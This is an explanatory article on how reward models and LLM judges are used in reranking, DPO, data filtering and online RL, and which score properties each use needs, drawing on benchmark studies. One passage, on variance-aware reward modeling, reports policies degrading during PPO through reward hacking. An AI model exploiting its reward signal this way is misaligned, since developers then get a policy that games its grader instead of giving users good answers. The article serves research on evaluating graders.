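# How the use of a reward model or judge changes which of its properties matter

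## What does each use take from a reward model or judge?

Reward models and judge models grade the text that language models produce. Developers use them because much of what they want from an answer, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, is hard to specify exactly, and because training requires more answers than people can grade. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists reinforcement learning, online preference training, data filtering and methods that use extra computation at answering time among the uses of such graders. Four uses matter most here: picking the best of several answers, labelling preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), filtering training data, and supplying the reward in online reinforcement learning (RL). Benchmarks mostly rate a grader by one accuracy figure, but a grader that is good for one use need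 not be good for the others, because each use depends on a different feature of the scores.

### Policies, graders and true quality

The language model that writes the answers is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y | x), and sampling means drawing an answer according to those probabilities. A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually add a final layer that outputs a number to an ordinary language model and train it on examples of better and worse answers. Process reward models, a variant, score each step of a solution. A *judge* is a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and writes a score or verdict, often after a critique.

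Graders also differ in how many answers they take at once. A *pointwise* grader scores one answer on its own, while a *pairwise* grader takes two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a difference in how the trained grader works, not only in how it is trained. The usual reward model learns from pairs but then scores answers one at a time, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. Scoring n answers pointwise takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no set of scores reproduces them. But a pairwise judge can compare two close answers directly, while a pointwise grader needs a scale fine enough to separate them.

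*True quality* is what the scores should track. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the ground truth reward and treats it as unknown, with the reward model as a proxy. Experiments need a stand-in for it. For mathematics and code, a correctness check is usually enough. For open-ended answers, researchers often use a second reward model that they keep out of training. For example, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained policies against a 220-million-parameter reward model and graded the results with a much larger one, fitted to the same preference data. The most common measure of a grader is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that the grader puts in the same order as true quality does.

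### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking players from the results of their matches. Here the players are answers, and a match is a person's choice between two of them:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. To train the reward model, developers collect pairs in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻ and minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

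That loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out, adding any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt to all the scores doesn't change how well the model fits the data. Preference data of this kind therefore don't determine the level of the scores on each prompt.

The probabilities also depend on an assumption about human error, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Under this assumption, every answer has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's older model, which produces somewhat different probabilities for the same utilities but ranks the answers in the same order. Sun and colleagues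 conclude that a reward model needs to recover true quality only up to a strictly increasing transformation, since its purpose is to identify good answers. That requirement is sufficient for some uses but too weak for others, as the four pipelines show.

### Four pipelines

In *best-of-n reranking* the policy stays as it is. It samples n answers to a user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true quality of the returned answer as

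V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Here u is the rank of an answer's score among the policy's possible answers to that prompt, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that rank. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest-ranked answers as n grows. The integral depends on the scores only through their ranks.

*Direct preference optimization* uses the grader once, before training starts. In the procedure that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, the starting policy π₀ samples two answers to each prompt and human annotators mark the better one. A reward model or judge can do the marking instead. Training then runs on this fixed set of pairs and minimises −log σ(h), where

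h = β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)].

The quantity h measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. Training gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, but this weight comes from the policy's own probabilities. The judge's scores are used only to decide which answer is y⁺, so a pair with scores of 0.54 and 0.53 yields the same label as one with scores of 1.0 and 0.0.

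Some developers keep more of the judgment by using a *soft label*, a probability p that y₁ is the better answer. The loss becomes −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h), with y₁ in place of y⁺ and y₂ in place of y⁻. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, p is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), so the size of the reward difference now matters, and it has to equal the log-odds that y₁ is better for p to be the correct probability.

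*Data filtering* starts from a collection of prompts and answers, which may come from the policy, other models or people. The grader scores each answer, the developer keeps those above some threshold, and the policy learns to imitate them. If the developer instead keeps the best answer to each prompt, the filter is doing reranking. A fixed threshold differs because it compares answers to unrelated prompts, so a proof in number theory and a recipe for soup must reach the same score to be kept.

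In *online RL*, the grader is used throughout training. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes some more likely and others less likely. Then the changed policy samples again. *IRPM* (2026) describes how GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers per prompt and uses their average reward as a baseline. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus this average, and the update depends on the advantage's sign and size. Developers usually add a *KL penalty* for moving the answer distribution away from the starting policy's, so that training maximises the expected score minus β times the distance moved. The numerical scores themselves enter the calculation for every new batch of answers.

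### Which changes to the scores do no harm

One way to compare the uses is to ask how much the scores could change without changing the result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group all possible reward functions in two ways, by the result they lead to in an application and by how well they fit the training data. The data suffice for the application if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well also lead to the same result.

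| Use | What decides the result | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n reranking | Order of the answers to one prompt | Any strictly increasing change, even a different one for each prompt | A new answer at the top of the pool |
| DPO with plain labels | Sign of the difference in each labelled pair | Any strictly increasing change, even a different one for each prompt | A swap within a labelled pair |
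| DPO with soft labels | Size of the difference in log-odds | A constant added to all answers to one prompt | Doubling every score |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | Level of each score, on every prompt | A change that moves no score across the threshold | A constant added on some prompts only |
| Online RL | Size of the differences between the policy's answers to one prompt | A constant added to all answers to one prompt | Stretching or squeezing the gaps |

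Preference data don't determine C(x). This does no harm in four of the five rows, because C(x) cancels when the use compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters for a fixed threshold. Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs doesn't guarantee that a score of 2 on one prompt matches a score of 2 on another, though a network may happen to learn comparable levels. Sun and colleagues argue for also collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work instead shifted the scores so that their average was zero on every prompt. The shift is harmless for online RL, but it removes the information a threshold filter relies on, since a prompt with only poor answers then has the same average score as a prompt with only good ones.

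In online RL, a shared constant drops out of the advantage because it raises the baseline by the same amount as each score, but the size of the gaps between scores still matters. With a KL penalty, the best attainable policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two answers by exp((r₁ − r₀)/β), where r₁ and r₀ are their scores. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats a reference answer with probability 0.99 and another beats it with probability 0.999. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the gap in raw Bradley–Terry scores is about 2.3, so with β = 1 training favours the slightly better answer by a factor of ten. The researchers then replaced each score by log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This change is strictly increasing, so it preserves every ranking and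 best-of-n reranking would return the same answer, but the factor in training falls to 1.01.

Order still has some value in online RL. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, its optimal policy improves on the starting one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular size of improvement, and it concerns the end point of training, not how long the policy takes to get there.

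### Two meanings of calibration

Papers in this area use *calibration* for two properties, often without saying which they mean. *Probability calibration* means that a grader's confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the judgments it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Cross-prompt comparability* means that the same score stands for the same quality on every prompt. Soft labels require probability calibration, and a fixed threshold requires cross-prompt comparability.

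A grader can have either property without the other. If a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities are exactly right, adding 5 to its scores on half of the prompts keeps them right, because the differences within each prompt stay the same. But answers to those prompts now pass a fixed threshold more easily, though they are no better. Similarly, a judge's marks from 1 to 10 may mean the same thing on every prompt but give the wrong probabilities. The logistic function converts a gap of 3 marks to a probability of 95%, while the answer with the higher mark may win only 70% of the time.

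Liu and colleagues name calibration as the main weakness of pointwise reward models, and they use the word to mean comparability. Such a model has to learn a scale that holds across prompts, domains, styles and levels of difficulty, and they advise treating its scores mainly as a ranking unless someone has validated the scale. Other papers use the word differently. The "calibration curve" of Gui and colleagues is the function Q(u) above, which involves neither probabilities nor comparable levels. Malik and colleagues call a reward model well calibrated if it gives similar scores to equally valid answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow.

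### Four answers and two judges

Scores that put answers in the same order can have different gaps between them. In a small example, a policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/4, and two pointwise judges score the answers.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.51 | 0.0 |

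Four answers make six pairs. Judge A orders all six correctly, though it separates neighbouring answers by only 0.01. Judge B orders five correctly. It swaps the two best answers but leaves a wide gap between them and the two poor ones. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the signs of the score differences, so judge A does better on it. It doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Razin and colleagues capture that with the *reward variance*, the spread of the scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to give. Which judge a developer should prefer depends on the use.

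## Does the same reward model do equally well in every use?

The four-answer example is artificial, but several groups have compared how real reward models perform in different uses. A model that does well in one use often does not do well in another. In one comparison of 17 reward models, the one that did best at reranking barely improved the policy it trained with online RL, raising its average score on a set of standard tests from 54.1 to 54.5.

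### Reranking and online RL

That comparison was published with RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets the point if it scores the correct answer highest, so random scoring would get 25%. Malik and colleagues tested reward models in both reranking and online RL to see whether the benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is.

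To test reranking, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. They then graded the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores and reranking results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The factuality part of the benchmark was the best single predictor, and the maths part predicted results on both maths and code.

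For online RL, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. Before this training, the model scored 54.1. A version trained with DPO, on preference data the researchers also used for their reward models, scored 60.3.

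The researchers deliberately made three of the 17 reward models bad by training them on flipped preference labels. The policies trained with these models scored 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4, so the benchmark does identify reward models that are too poor for PPO. Above that level, the benchmark score is of little use for predicting how good the policy will be. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO model. The one with the lowest benchmark score was also the worst of the nine at reranking, almost six points behind the best, yet its policy scored 60.2.

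Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found this plateau in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where a better reward model helped PPO on grade-school maths but made little difference elsewhere.

### The effect of model lineage

The remaining five reward models scored well on the benchmark, from 65.6 to 72.9, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 58.5. Three of these reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The other two started from a Tulu model but learned only from the Skywork preference mix, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. The table compares some of these reward models with others that match the policy better.

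| Starting model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Reranking | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The reward models in the top two rows differ only in their starting model, as do those in the next two rows. Within each pair, the preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data were the same. In both pairs, the Llama-based reward model did better on the benchmark and at reranking, but the policy trained with it scored lower, by 5.9 points in one pair and 3.1 in the other. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs for these reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

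The two lineages are closely related, because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

Unlike a mismatch in lineage, which harmed only PPO, a mismatch in prompts may harm both PPO and reranking. The Skywork-only reward model in the last row did worse than the Tulu-trained one in both uses, despite a higher benchmark score. But the comparison includes only two Skywork-only reward models, which is thin evidence for a general rule.

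Nobody has fully explained the lineage effect. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family of models. When reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, the Tulu-based ones ranked Tulu's answers higher than the others did, and the results for Llama and Qwen were similar. This preference can't fully explain the effect, because a bonus for everything that sounds like Tulu raises the scores of all the policy's answers equally and so cancels out of the advantage. The Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers, so they could evidently tell good ones from bad ones at the start of training.

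The researchers advise copying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### DPO and human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a similar test for DPO, with people as the final graders. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-known reward models each scored the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scored answer to a prompt became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected one. They trained Llama on each of the nine sets of pairs, then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

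The choice of reward model affected how well the trained policy performed. Four policies were clearly better than the untrained model, and four others scored slightly below it. The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena's scale and the untrained model scored 1178, so the best policy should win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two.

The researchers then checked which measurements of a reward model would have predicted these scores. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences did best. Agreement between the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and human voters' ranking predicted almost nothing. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it is more fine-grained. This makes sense for DPO, which takes a label from each pair. A reward model can get the average quality of 20 language models right while mislabelling many individual pairs, because the errors cancel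 out. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy, at 57%. The policy trained on its labels did no better than the untrained model.

They measured each reward model on six categories of prompt, including hard prompts, coding and maths, and put the results on a common scale. Their "lower bound" finding is that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the human votes better than its average did. With accuracy as the measure, the correlation peaked at 0.80. So a reward model that is decent everywhere may be a better choice than one that is excellent at most things and poor at coding. The researchers' explanation is that the policy can exploit any weakness during training. That fits online RL better than their own experiment, in which the pairs were fixed in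 advance and the policy could not search for weak spots. In DPO, a weak category may do harm because it contributes many wrong labels.

Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on reranking, having them pick correct answers from pools of up to 32 on tasks with a known solution. InternLM2-20B-Reward came second of the nine, but its DPO policy scored 1173, just below the untrained model. The smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward was worse at reranking, but its policy scored 1204. This looks like another case of reward models ranking differently in different uses, but it's weaker evidence than the Llama and Tulu pairs, because the reranking test measured correctness and the Arena measured what people liked. A reward model could do better on one than the other even if both tests had used reranking.

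### Similar rankings, very different results

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It tested whether reward models can tell which of two generally good answers suits a particular user. The study used six reward models both to rerank 16 answers and to train a policy with PPO, starting each time from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A larger language model then judged the answers against the user's criteria.

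The data can't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark's predictive advantage grows from reranking to PPO. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reranking results and 0.37 with the PPO results. The six reward models finished in the same order in both uses, except that the fourth and fifth changed places, and this one swap accounts for the whole difference between the two correlations. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers point out that they estimated each reward model's accuracy from roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but this makes the individual accuracies precise without adding to the number of reward models compared.

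The raw scores are more informative than the correlations. The starting policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Reranking | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Reranking improved on the starting policy with every reward model, and by fairly similar amounts. PPO more than doubled the score with two of the reward models and lowered it below the starting level with two others. The two uses rank the reward models in much the same order, but the order doesn't show that the lowest-ranked one improves the policy slightly in reranking and makes it much worse in PPO. Accuracy can also mislead, since InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six but came second in both uses.

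The PPO setup probably made the differences larger than usual. Ma and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0, so the reward included no penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

### How much the correlations prove

A correlation depends on which reward models are in the sample as well as on how the use works, so the 0.87 for reranking and the flat PPO results are not enough to conclude that accuracy matters for reranking and hardly matters for RL. Malik and colleagues publish scores for their 17 reward models. Across all 17, the benchmark score correlates 0.91 with reranking and 0.72 with PPO. Leaving out the single worst reward model lowers the reranking figure only to 0.87, but the PPO figure drops to 0.21. Leaving out all three of the deliberately spoiled reward models lowers the reranking figure to 0.65 and makes the PPO correlation strongly negative, at −0.72.

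Restricting the range of reward models lowers correlations in other studies too. Frick and colleagues report that scores on the original RewardBench correlated *negatively* with their human votes, but they had chosen their nine reward models partly for high scores on that benchmark, which left little variation in those scores. With only nine models, the 0.80 correlation for accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96.

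*R-Align* (2026) reports weak correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38, between the accuracy of judges that write out their reasoning and the quality of the policies trained with them. But on one of its three benchmarks, all the judges had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so accuracy could hardly have separated them. Another measure, which accounts for the consistency of the judge's reasoning, correlated with the same policy results at 0.92 or more, so noise in those results is not a good explanation for the weak correlations. Some of the judges were the paper's own, so the 0.92 figure needs to be tested on judges from other groups.

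The outcome can also vary too little to show differences between reward models. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the nine well-matched reward models produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other. Two of the nine had the same starting model, data and listed training settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so most of the variation among the nine could be chance. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any decline later in training. For reranking, they looked for a sensitive test. They tried stronger models as generators but dropped them because too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to matter. Harder tests for the PPO policies might well have revealed differences between the nine.

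These objections weaken the general claim that accuracy matters little in RL. They don't apply to the matched Llama and Tulu pairs, which don't rely on a correlation. In each pair, the reward model that was better at reranking produced a worse policy when used for PPO training. The PPO gaps within these matched pairs are also larger than those between near-identical reward models, which were 0.8 points for the Tulu pair just mentioned and 1.3 points for two Llama-based models.

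The reward models graded test questions in reranking but training prompts in PPO, and this difference might explain some of the results. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the second pair's results, since both of its reward models had learned from the same preference mix that supplied the PPO prompts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) avoids the problem by testing both uses on held-out prompts and grading all the answers with the same larger reward model. Its policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Three of the reward models, a standard Bradley–Terry model and two alternatives, gave similar results in best-of-n reranking. In PPO, the policies trained with the two alternatives soon got worse, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The paper's own method did well in both uses.

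So a reward model can be good for both reranking and PPO, but a reranking test can't show whether it will work well in PPO. Neither experiment isolates the property responsible for the difference in PPO results. An obvious candidate is the size of the gaps between scores, which reranking ignores.

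## What does best-of-n reranking need?

Best-of-n reranking needs a grader whose top choice is a good answer. Judges that do well on the usual measures are often bad at picking one, because those measures include many easy comparisons and many judges give the same top score to several answers.

### Where the selected answers come from

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that different answers never tie. Let F be an answer's score quantile, the probability that a fresh answer from the policy to the same prompt gets a lower score. An answer at quantile F wins only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples can be the winner, so the density of winners at quantile F is n Fⁿ⁻¹. Gui and colleagues use this density as the weight in their integral for V(n).

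The winner comes from the top tenth of the policy's answers, by score, unless all n samples miss it. The probability that the winner is in the top tenth is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for n = 4 and 81% for n = 16. With 16 samples, the winner comes from the bottom half once in 65,536 prompts on average.

A grader that confuses mediocre answers with bad ones therefore does almost no harm. But F is the quantile of the score, not of true quality, so a bad answer with an inflated score moves into the high quantiles that best-of-n selects from. Underrating a good answer usually does less harm, because the pool may contain another good one. When n is very large, even rare overrating can determine which answer is selected.

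### Pairwise accuracy and the top answer

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, so it can be high even when the judge ranks a bad answer first. Suppose a judge orders 16 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The answers form 120 pairs, and the judge is wrong on the 15 that include the misplaced answer. Its pairwise accuracy is 105/120, or 87.5%, but reranking with it returns the worst answer. A judge that puts the best answer first and the other 15 in reverse order has a pairwise accuracy of 12.5%, but reranking with it returns the best answer.

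Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the policy and the number of samples. Such a model orders every pair of answers by true quality, so its top answer in any pool is also the best one. The theorem doesn't cover graders that make mistakes, and for those it matters which answers they misrank.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses two measures that look only at the selected answer. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the judge picks the truly best answer in the pool. *Recovery* is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

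recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick),

with each quality averaged over prompts. A recovery of 0% means that the judge is no better than chance, and 100% means that it always finds an answer as good as the best.

When the pool contains all four answers from the example, judge A picks the one with quality 1.0 and judge B picks the one with quality 0.8. A random pick averages 0.5, so judge B's recovery is 60%, although its top-1 accuracy is zero. Recovery is more useful than top-1 accuracy when several answers are nearly as good as the best, because choosing the second-best then loses little quality.

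The ranking of real judges can also depend on the measure. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026), language models scored correct and incorrect solutions to research-level maths problems. The highest-scored solution was correct 72.1% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 67.2% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. But when correct solutions were paired with incorrect ones, the larger model was slightly better at scoring the correct one higher (71.4% against 69.0%, with ties counted as half). The set has only 192 problems, most of them variants of one another, so these differences could be due to chance.

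*Top-1 accuracy* is also harder to achieve because the best answer has to beat every other answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, reports that accuracy fell when judges had to find one verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of comparing it with a single alternative. It concludes that judge scores are less reliable for best-of-n selection. But part of the drop comes from the number of comparisons. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right in 80% of comparisons gets four in a row right only 41% of the time. The same scores can therefore produce a pairwise accuracy of 80% and a much lower top-1 accuracy.

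### Agreement between prompts and within prompts

Many developers check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of prompts and answers. The correlation reflects the judge's ability to pick the best answer to a given prompt, which is the only ability reranking needs, but it also reflects the judge's ability to tell which prompts get better answers in general.

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers of similar quality: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

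The selections were poor. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random choice among four answers.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the judge had given all four answers to each prompt its average score for that prompt, its overall correlation would have been slightly higher, about 0.48, but it would have been useless for reranking.

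The within-prompt correlation is a better guide to recovery. If scores and true quality within a prompt are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ and no ties, then an answer with score s has an average quality of ρs. The highest-scored answer therefore has an average quality of ρ times the expected highest score. Because scores and quality have the same distribution, the expected highest score equals the expected quality of the best answer, so recovery is exactly ρ for any n. Under these assumptions, recovery for this judge would be 27%. Actual recovery was lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from the assumptions.

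Five other judges scored answers to a sample of 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation, the usual check, was higher than within-prompt correlation for every judge, so it made all of them look more useful than they were. But it ranked the five judges in the same order as their recovery did, while within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. In this small sample, overall correlation was therefore a fair guide to which judge to choose.

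The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations also depends on the task. On a set of maths problems with answers marked right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between prompts, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Recovery was still only 30%.

The main experiment has two important limits. Landesberg took the reference scores in the released data as given, so errors in them count against the judge. The four answers also came from a mixture of models and instructions, whereas a deployed system usually samples all its answers from one policy. In a pilot with one policy, recovery was 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70, but the pilot had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2 as the reference.

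### Pools from a single policy

A judge that can separate good answers from obviously bad ones may still struggle to choose among answers from one policy, which tend to be alike. Landesberg also had a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

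Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges on pools from one policy at a time. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers maths, code and instruction following. It includes ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight policies, or generators, with 6.7 to 72 billion. For each prompt, a generator wrote one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and nine more by random sampling. The researchers measured each judge's *normalized helpfulness*,

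h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_best − p_greedy),

where p is the average performance of the judge's picks, the greedy answers or the best answers in the pools. This differs from recovery in its starting point. Greedy answers are usually better than random samples, so picking at random gives a helpfulness of −0.193. A judge can beat chance and still be worse than having no judge at all.

| Grader | Reranking | Beam search | Refinement |
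|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | n/a |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | n/a |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | n/a | n/a |
| Process reward model, 7B | n/a | 0.195 | n/a |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | n/a |

Small judges did about as well as large ones on the original RewardBench but much worse in reranking. Skywork's 8B and 70B judges differed by only four points of accuracy on RewardBench, but the 70B judge was more than four times as helpful in reranking. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style or formatting. Reranking compares answers from a single generator, which offer fewer such clues.

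The benefit also varied by subject. Most judges helped with instruction following when they compared answers in pairs, and helped less with maths. On code, most did worse than the greedy answer, even when the judge was larger relative to the generator. On the maths sets GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer in the pool. A judge that improves on greedy decoding may therefore still not be worth using if a vote is possible.

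Zhou and colleagues also used the judges in beam search, which selects among unfinished answers. The generator writes ten possible first steps, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each of those in two ways. The judge then chooses among these ten, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The judges' results in beam search correlated closely with their results in reranking, so both tasks seem to need much the same ability. But every judge did worse than a process reward model, trained to score steps, that had only 7 billion parameters.

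In the refinement test, the judge wrote a critique of an answer and the generator revised it, up to nine times. The judge then chose among all the versions. The refinement column in the table divides the result by the better of two baselines, reranking ten samples and greedy decoding. Every judge's value is below 1, which means that refinement did worse than the better baseline. Zhou and colleagues read over 100 refinements and found that the critiques included praise for wrong answers because they were easy to follow, and requests for changes of style to correct answers. Choosing a good answer and explaining how to improve a poor one appear to be separate skills.

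### Ties and saturated scores

The selection formula assumes continuous scores, which ordinary reward models come close to producing. A judge that writes a whole number often gives several answers the same top score, and the system then has to choose among them at random. Landesberg found that at least two of the four answers shared the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Over the full benchmark, the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of all pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores.

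The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. Landesberg attributes the ties to this coarse scale, but it can't be the whole explanation. If a judge scored four answers independently and used 20 levels equally often, answers would tie for the top score only about 10% of the time. Scores for the same prompt must therefore have bunched on a few levels. Landesberg's own calculation of the effect of coarser scores supports this. At a fixed noise level, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five.

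Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found similar bunching in 12 judges. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer according to GPT-4, and had the judges rate each answer separately. Most ratings fell near the top of the scale, even for the worse answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%.

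A scale from 1 to 10 helped this judge, but less than the fall in ties suggests, because it broke some of the old ties in favor of the worse answer. It now rated the better answer higher in 61.2% of pairs and tied only 27.1%, but the share in which it rated the worse answer higher rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

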